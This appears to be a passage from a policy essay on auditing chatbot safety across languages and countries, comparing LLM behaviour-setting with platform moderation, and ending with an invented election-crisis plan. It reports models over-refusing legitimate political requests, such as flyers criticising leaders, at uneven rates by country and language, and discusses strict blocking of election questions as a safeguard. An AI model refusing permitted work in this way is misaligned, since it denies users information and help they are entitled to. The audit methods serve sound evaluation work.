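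Researchers have responded by asking native speakers to write test prompts from scratch. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) includes harmful and harmless prompts by native speakers about Southeast Asian customs and taboos. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 categories of harm for each country, based on local laws, institutions and online platforms. It separately tests whether a model notices cultural sensitivities in everyday requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, describes a general move in this direction.

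Prompts written originally in each language are better than translated ones for finding local problems, but they make languages harder to compare. If a model fails 10 percent of the Thai prompts and 20 percent of the Malay ones, the Malay authors may have written harder prompts. Translated prompts make the comparison easier, so a good audit needs both kinds.

### An audit of one chatbot

To test whether a chatbot treats Kenyans and Tanzanians, and English and Swahili speakers, as its developer says it does, an auditor should write down which differences the developer's published rules allow before sending any prompts. For example, advice on selling khat may differ, but facts about the plant should stay the same. If the chatbot is ChatGPT, its answers should also include a notice when something is left out for legal reasons, as OpenAI has promised. An auditor who decides which differences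 are acceptable only after seeing the answers could easily excuse or condemn whatever turned up.

People from both countries should then write the prompts, half in Swahili and half in English, and translators should put each one into the other language so that neither language is always the translated one. A second translator should independently translate some of the prompts again, so the auditor can see how much the translation alone changes the answers. Other native speakers should check that each pair means the same thing and that local law doesn't turn a harmful request into a legal one, as it did with Eliot.

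The auditor should vary language and location separately, and test both ways in which a service might learn the location:

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | English, Swahili |
| Network connection | Nairobi, Dar es Salaam |
| Location stated to the model | Nairobi, Dar es Salaam, none |

That makes twelve combinations. If Swahili prompts get more evasive answers in all six of theirs, the language or its translation is probably responsible. If the answers change only with the stated city, the model is responding to the city the app supplies. An auditor who compared only English prompts from London with Swahili prompts from Dar es Salaam couldn't tell these explanations apart.

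The auditor should run every prompt at least three times in each combination, each time in a new conversation, because identical requests can produce different answers. In the test by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's answers to two identical requests for nearby businesses had only 23 percent of the recommended names in common. The auditor should finish all the runs within a few days, before the developer updates the model, and do some of them in the consumer app, because Claude's refusal rate, though low, differed between the app and the developer interface.

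With 220 prompts, this design produces 7,920 replies. Collecting them would be cheap, considering that Lipphardt and colleagues spent 5,104 euros on their whole study. Human review would cost more, because native speakers would need 132 hours to read every reply once at one minute each. Two people should review some of the replies to see how often they agree. Reviewers shouldn't know which location a reply came from, and they should use separate labels for refusing, leaving out facts, disagreeing with the user and assuming the wrong country's law. The NDSS study partly lumped these categories together. An AI judge could do some of the review, but only in languages where the auditor has checked its labels against those of human reviewers.

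Unlike BSR, which had no baseline for Meta's errors, the auditor chooses the prompts and can decide in advance which ones deserve an answer.

### How many prompts an audit needs

The figure of 220 comes from a standard calculation. Suppose the true rates of soft refusal are 14.3 percent in one language and 24.9 percent in the other. The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts needed in each language is roughly:

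*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. The part in square brackets is larger when the rates are closer to 50 percent, because results vary more by chance there. With these rates, the formula becomes 7.84 × 0.310 ÷ 0.0112, or about 216. A slightly more exact version gives about 220.

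An auditor who sends the same prompts in both languages may need fewer prompts. Suppose that 5 percent of prompts get a soft refusal only in German and 15.6 percent only in Zulu, while the rest get the same treatment in both. The rates still differ by 10.6 points, but about 140 matched prompts are enough to detect the gap, because differences in difficulty between prompts no longer add noise to the comparison.

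More detailed questions need many more prompts:

| What the auditor wants to detect | Independent prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 14.3% against 24.9%, one pair of languages | about 220 per language |
| The same gap in each of five subjects | about 1,100 per language |
| The same gap in any of the 78 pairs among 13 languages | about 500 per language |
| Half the gap, 14.3% against 19.6% | almost 800 per language |
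| Whether the gap is 10.6 points wider in one country than in another | about 430 per language in each country |

The third row is higher than the first because each of the 78 comparisons could produce a false alarm. The auditor therefore has to set a stricter threshold for each one, which takes more evidence to meet.

The prompts also have to be independent. Asking the same 22 questions ten times each produces 220 replies, but a model that dodges a question once will probably dodge it again. If there are *m* replies to each prompt and their correlation is *r*, then *N* replies are worth only about this many independent ones:

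*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Lipphardt and colleagues tested Gemini's answers about German politics with at most 20 prompts in at least 12 languages, which gave about 240 replies from each location. They don't report how strongly the replies to one prompt resembled each other across languages. If the correlation was 0.5, the 240 replies carried about as much statistical information as 37 independent ones. The gap between 29 percent in Brazil and 50 percent in India would then fall just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison, although the researchers calculated that chance would produce it less than once in 10,000 times.

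Wang and Suresh dealt with this problem by recalculating their results 5,000 times, each time with a different random selection of whole prompts and whole models, to see how much the results changed. The gap between English and Chinese remained when they removed any one model or subject. They had only 60 prompts, but the gap was often 40 points or more, and detecting a gap that large takes far fewer prompts than detecting one of 10 points.

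The NDSS collection was big enough to compare whole languages, but it had few prompts on particular countries and subjects. With 20 independent prompts per group, an auditor could reliably detect a rise from a 14 percent refusal rate only if the second group's rate was above 50 percent. The collection had five prompts on South African politics, so one changed answer in one language would move that language's refusal rate on the subject by 20 points.

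## How is setting a model's behavior unlike moderating posts?

A moderator decides what happens to something another person wrote, while a developer decides how its own product should answer. Some scholars still think the two jobs are similar enough to compare, and Abiri (2024) makes the strongest case in *Generative AI as Digital Media*. He argues that chatbots continue what search engines and social media started, because a few global companies again use algorithms to shape what people read, bypassing the local editors and institutions that used to do so. He would therefore adapt proposals for regulating social media instead of treating AI as wholly new.

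Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, also think AI companies can prevent some harm by learning from platforms' experience. But they note that moderation mostly concerns what users may post, while disputes about LLMs concern what the product tells the user. Both authors have an interest in making the comparison because they sit on the Oversight Board, which wants a role in AI.

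Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, worry that scandals over social media pushed AI companies into overly strict rules from the start. In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team argues that platforms spent fifteen years asking whether each post should stay up, when they should have asked what kind of information environment they wanted.

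European regulators have accepted part of the comparison. In 2024, Abiri thought the Digital Services Act probably didn't cover generative AI. But on August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the service poses, including those to elections and public security.

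ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its 159.1 million EU search users. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say the status of ordinary chat, which may not search the web, is still unsettled. OpenAI might have to assess chat as a "related system".

### The developer writes the answer

Users wrote the incitement that Facebook left up in Ethiopia, but if a chatbot produces incitement in Amharic, the developer's own product wrote it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play with chatbots, describes this as a crucial difference between chatbots and sites where people post their own fiction. Chatbot users disagreed about who was responsible for the output, and those who shape the characters and plots may see themselves as co-authors.

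In the US, Section 230 shields platforms from most liability for users' posts. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree LLMs will get no similar protection. According to Forum AI, a federal judge in a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy declined to accept Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's responses. The case settled in early 2026, leaving other courts to decide whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots write.

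It is also less clear whose speech a government restricts when it regulates a chatbot. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether forcing developers to adopt stricter or looser rules would infringe anyone's speech rights. When India makes Meta hide a post, the person who wrote it has an obvious complaint, but if a chatbot stops discussing a subject, the strongest complaint may come from users who wanted to read about it.

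The argument that a company should answer for how it treats each language is stronger for AI models than for social media, because the company's own model produces the answers. Facebook could partly defend itself by saying that it hadn't written the enormous number of posts on its platform. A developer chooses to offer its model in a language and can test the answers before release. Laws that protect hosts offer weaker lessons for AI models because they assume someone else wrote the content.

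Those lessons fit better where a company hosts other people's models, the subject of *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes one such case. In 2022 a developer uploaded a model trained on posts from the far-right board 4chan to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face blocked downloads but left the model's page and the discussion up, and some members called this censorship, a complaint Facebook has also faced.

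### Nobody else sees the conversation

Professor Meareg Amare's son could report the posts about his father because he could see them. If a chatbot had privately told someone that the professor was helping the enemy, neither the family nor the volunteers who sent lists of dangerous posts to Facebook would have known.

Platforms also learned from how posts spread. Forum AI explains that a misinformation classifier might barely use a post's words and instead detect unusually fast or coordinated resharing. Most chats involve one person and one model, so there is no resharing to measure. AI companies can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but they depend much more on understanding the text than platforms do.

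The privacy of a model's answers is a problem for low-resource languages. Software can notice that a Tigrinya post is spreading unusually fast without understanding Tigrinya, but it can't judge a private answer by how it spreads. This makes it even more important for a company to have people and tools that understand a language before a crisis.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama point out that a chatbot's output doesn't automatically reach the public. This weakens the case for copying platforms' strictest rules. One of the six tests in the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guide to judging incitement, is how widely the speech spreads. They consider spread less of a concern for chatbots, yet found that developers' hate speech policies in January 2024 seemed even stricter than platforms'.

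Their argument works well for a student who wants to understand a hateful ideology, but less well for a wrong answer to a common question. If 10,000 people separately ask a chatbot where to vote and it sends 1,000 of them to the wrong place, the damage is similar to that of a false post read by 1,000 people. But someone can write a correction under the post, while each of the misdirected chatbot users would have to discover the mistake alone.

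### There is no removed post to restore

A successful appeal restores a removed post. When a chatbot refuses to write something, there is nothing to restore, so the user either rewords the request or gives up. A user who gets a misleading answer may not know there is anything to complain about.

Lipphardt and colleagues cite a study of 14 generative AI tools in which users were frustrated by moderation mistakes and by poor support afterward. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) notes that companies have mostly written their own policies for these tools and that there is little research on how well they enforce them.

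Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to an answer, receive a reply and reach a person in cases of severe harm. This would serve the same purpose as appealing a moderation decision, but the remedy is different. A platform can settle an appeal by restoring one video, while a developer has to improve the answers that later users get. One successful complaint can therefore help thousands of people who never complained.

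Corrections are also harder to make last in a model. Carozza and Nossel say that once a company has legitimately removed problematic content, its bots must not produce the same information again. Platforms can match copies of a known image, but a model can repeat a false accusation in new words. A developer would have to test many versions of the question in every language people might use to ask it.

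The lack of appeals also removes a source of statistics. Gahntz suggests that AI companies could report how often they reject prompts and how often users report the output. Those numbers would help, but a count of rejected prompts would leave out the evasive answers that made up most of the refusals in Zulu.

The case for letting people challenge a company's decisions is unchanged, then, but developers can't meet it by copying platforms' appeal forms.

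### A model can ask a question

A moderator had less than a minute to judge a khat video and could usually only keep it or remove it. Platforms could also label a post or show it to fewer people, but they couldn't rewrite it. A model can ask which country the user is in, or explain the law in both Kenya and Tanzania.

Many disputes over platforms arose because platforms had to choose one outcome for everyone who saw a post. A model can describe a disagreement to both sides, which weakens the inference that countries with different norms need different rules. Forum AI considers what a model should say a more productive question than what to take down, because people with relevant expertise can help answer it.

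More choices also allow more kinds of mistakes. Lipphardt and colleagues note that search engines show several results, while an LLM usually gives one confident answer. A one-sided summary can do as much harm as a refusal and is harder to notice. The Oversight Board's model auditors had to decide whether a "satirical" poem that contained no criticism counted as a refusal, and they decided that it did.

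Asking for context also has a drawback. A question about location is harmless to a farmer who wants a buyer, but might frighten a dissident who asks how to organize a protest. The model could instead describe the laws of several countries and let the dissident find the ones that apply. The Future of Free Speech, the group that published Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's report, said in a later study that some models were starting to engage with controversial requests instead of evading them.

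### One change can reach every language

Facebook's hate speech classifiers reached new countries slowly, but an improvement in a model's training can reach many languages in one release. In the joint test by AI safety institutes, models were generally only slightly less safe in other languages than in English, so safety training seems to carry over between languages, though unevenly. This weakens the case that small languages must always wait years for improvements.

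Mistakes can spread the same way. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to fine-tuning meant to make Gemini's images of people more diverse. That adjustment made sense for a picture of doctors but not for one of German officers in 1943. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) compares the resulting accusations of anti-conservative bias with those Facebook had faced almost a decade earlier.

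The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* suggests that one country's speech restrictions can also affect what models write for users in other countries. In March 2026 the Board sent ten models English prompts from Australia, asking for protest flyers and satirical poems criticizing leaders and governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish such criticism, and 14 percent of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

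| Model | Refused, places that allow criticism | Refused, places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Local law can't fully explain the pattern, because Taiwan protects political speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Perhaps the models learned to be cautious about subjects connected with China, but the Board couldn't determine the cause.

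A post geoblocked in Thailand stays visible in Australia. But if a model learns the same restriction in training, products that other companies build on it may apply it wherever they operate. The Board tested only in English, so its results show restrictions crossing borders but don't show whether they also cross languages. The results still strengthen the case for testing every supported language before a release, because nobody can limit a training mistake to the country it came from.

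Some changes to a model's behavior don't apply evenly across languages. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, Microsoft added a layer to its Copilot chatbot that blocked answers about elections. Stanusch and colleagues sent Copilot 100 election prompts in each of ten languages, twice. It blocked 93 percent of the prompts about the EU election in English, 28 percent in Dutch and 23 percent in Greek. They call this kind of added block "active" moderation, as opposed to "passive" moderation through training. Active moderation brings back a problem from social media, where moderation tools work better in some languages than in others.

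### Outsiders can ask again

To test how Facebook handled a slur, someone had to find a post that contained it or publish one, and publishing one could hurt readers and get the tester banned. Human Rights Myanmar spent a year collecting 232 posts. With AI models, the Oversight Board could plan 14,000 prompts and received 13,524 usable replies, without exposing the public to any of them.

Giving a model the same prompt several times also shows the range of what it produces, which a single response can't show. For *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024), a scholar of content moderation, repeated the same prompts on three AI tools to see which kinds of stories they tended to produce and which they left out.

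If a model gives a bad answer with probability *p* each time someone asks, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer in *k* independent tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model answers a prompt wrongly 10 percent of the time, an auditor has a 19 percent chance of catching the problem in two tries and a 41 percent chance in five. The auditor needs 22 tries for a 90 percent chance. The Board's five repetitions were enough to estimate averages over thousands of prompts, but could easily miss an occasional failure on a single prompt.

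Because of this difference, outsiders can measure much of the unequal treatment by models themselves, whereas with platforms they learn about it mainly from leaks and lawsuits. But they still can't see why it happens. Some models' responses to the Board cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but the same models then produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. A model's account of its own rules is therefore no better evidence of the reasons for unequal treatment than a platform's vague removal notice.

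Repeated testing also has to continue. Three months after their first tests, Stanusch and colleagues retested Copilot in four languages. Its blocking rate had fallen from 90 to 30 percent in English and from 80 to 28 percent in Polish. Copilot now treated the languages similarly, but only because it had become much more permissive in all of them. Microsoft had said little about the change, and the researchers found it by chance.

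Some of the missing evidence may become available in Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect vetted researchers to be able to request data from OpenAI under the Digital Services Act, to study risks and assess whether the company's remedies work. The data could show what people really ask, which invented prompts can't.

### Is a country the right unit?

All these comparisons assume that people within a country want roughly the same thing. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* by asking 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions and found that ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On average, people in the Arab and Latin American regions found the comments most offensive.

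But the ratings differed much less between regions than between people. Individual differences accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in the ratings, country for 2.9 percent and region for 0.7 percent. With roughly 150,000 ratings, even a small regional gap can be statistically significant. A developer who knew that someone was Egyptian would still have very little idea whether a particular joke would offend them.

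The study probably understates national differences. All the participants read English well and the comments came from English-language collections, so it left out people who speak only Quechua and insults that exist only in Tamil. It also measured people's taste rather than their knowledge. Two Kenyans may disagree about whether a Kenyan insult is serious, but both are more likely than a Canadian to recognize it.

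Davani and colleagues found more variation between countries than between regions, and far more within countries than between either. Their figures are a better argument against using broad regions, like the ones TikTok drew for its dress rules, than against using countries.

How a model should behave may also depend on the setting. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that the same person finds different content appropriate at different times and places. A chatbot in a computer game for adults should behave differently from one in a game for children, whatever country the players are in.

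Travelers and emigrants cause trouble for any system based on location. Suppose a Thai student in Sydney asks for a flyer against Thailand's king. When the Board made such a request from an Australian connection, Gemini 3 Pro refused and cited Thai law. A better answer would provide the flyer and mention that the student could face prosecution on returning home. If the student visits Bangkok, the legal risk changes immediately while the student's opinions and language stay the same.

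A user's language is also an unreliable sign of their country or culture. Chinese prompts led models to assume China's institutions even when the user might have been in Berlin. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a Brazilian researcher who warns that people in Senegal may get answers shaped by French and by colonial history. He also notes that Nigeria has about 500 languages, so anyone building a single "Nigerian" version of a chatbot would have to choose which Nigerians it represents.

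Some groups are building their own models. India's government-backed BharatGen project, for example, trained one on data that was 25 percent Indian-language, compared with about 0.01 percent for large mainstream models. This should improve the model's coverage of India, but a national model can still underrepresent the country's minorities. The article warns of arguments over who should govern such models and what they should be allowed to contain.

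Abiri faces the same difficulty. He wants developers to refine regional versions of their models and let local civil society set the detailed rules. Local groups would catch many mistakes that a team in California would miss. But in a divided country they may disagree bitterly, and a government can decide which of them may operate. Adapting models to each individual avoids choosing among these groups, but Abiri warns that personalized chatbots could put people in narrower echo chambers.

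A developer can avoid some of these problems by using different information for different decisions. The user's location is the best guide to which laws apply, and the user's own words are the best guide to language and taste. The model's account of who won an election should not depend on either.

### An illustration: two languages and a violent election

The following case is invented. A country of 20 million people will vote in six months. Most voters speak French, but a quarter speak a northern language with little digital text. After the last election, mobs killed people in the north. A developer's chatbot is popular in both languages.

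| When | What the developer does | Who decides | What it logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before | Tests 300 election questions in both languages and writes its emergency settings | An election lead, advised by native speakers and a local lawyer | Results by language, the settings and any objections |
| Final month | Keeps the same trained model in that country and edits only its instructions and sources | The election lead | Every edit, with a test before and after |
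| If violence begins | Turns on emergency settings for 72 hours at a time | The election lead and a human rights officer from another department | The reason, exact wording, start time and any contact with a government |
| Afterward | Turns the settings off and repeats the 300 questions | The same two people, with an outside reviewer | End time, remaining differences and known mistakes |

The advisers should come from both language communities and from more than one political camp. The developer should hear from the government, but a minister's request should never be enough to turn on the emergency settings. For results and polling places, the chatbot should rely on independent election observers as well as the official commission, in case the commission favors the ruling party.

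Asking each question five times in both languages gives 3,000 answers, which native speakers could review in about 50 hours at one minute each. Suppose they find that 1 percent of the answers about voting are wrong in French and 8 percent are wrong in the northern language. The developer has little time to collect new training data, so it has to choose whether the model should refuse such questions, answer them anyway or respond with prewritten text.

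Stanusch and colleagues favor blocking election prompts strictly and consistently unless a company has another effective safeguard. In their tests, Gemini blocked 98 percent of election prompts, while ChatGPT answered most of them and wrongly said that no EU country had compulsory voting. But blocking correct answers also hurts voters, especially northern speakers who may have few other sources. For basic questions such as polling hours, the best choice is probably text that native speakers have written and checked. Such text can't answer every follow-up question, and the chatbot should say so.

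Suppose a rumor spreads on election day that northern polling stations have closed. That day, 40,000 people use the chatbot in the northern language, 200 of them ask about the rumor, and the chatbot wrongly confirms the closure to 20. Reviewers who read 500 random conversations would have only about a 22 percent chance of finding one of those answers. If they instead asked the chatbot about the rumor 50 times, they would have a 99.5 percent chance of seeing the mistake. But they would first have to know about the rumor, so the developer needs people in the north who can call someone with the power to act. Carozza and Nossel similarly want companies to bring in extra human experts during conflicts.

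That evening, two observer groups report killings, which meets the condition the developer wrote down months earlier. The emergency settings stop the chatbot from speculating about whether a named private person stole votes or spied for the other side. They also make it more careful with requests for posters that tell people to "defend" their village. The chatbot can offer a poster with a meeting place and first-aid advice but no call to bring weapons, which a moderator couldn't do. It should still answer questions about hospitals and safe roads, and give the time of its latest information.

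The settings will block some legitimate requests, such as those from a journalist who may need help investigating a named official who did steal votes. The rule should therefore cover only private people, and the chatbot should tell users that a temporary restriction applies.

The developer should also limit its logs, because a government could use a list of everyone who asked about protests to arrest them. It should count how often each setting changed an answer, by language, without storing users' names. It should set a short deadline for deleting any conversations it keeps to investigate mistakes.

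Each 72-hour period ends automatically unless both people renew it and record new evidence. All the settings end 14 days after the final court ruling on the result, or 60 days after the vote, whichever comes first. Those dates are arbitrary, and violence could return after the settings end. The developer can then turn them on again, but must make and publish a new decision to do so.

Repeating the 300 questions shows whether the chatbot has returned to normal in both languages. The developer then publishes the dates, settings and error rates in French and the northern language, and gives outside researchers the questions so they can check for themselves.

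The developer should also mark every conversation from the emergency before using any of them for training. Otherwise the next model might learn to answer questions about elections cautiously in every language, even though the rule was meant for one country for a few weeks.
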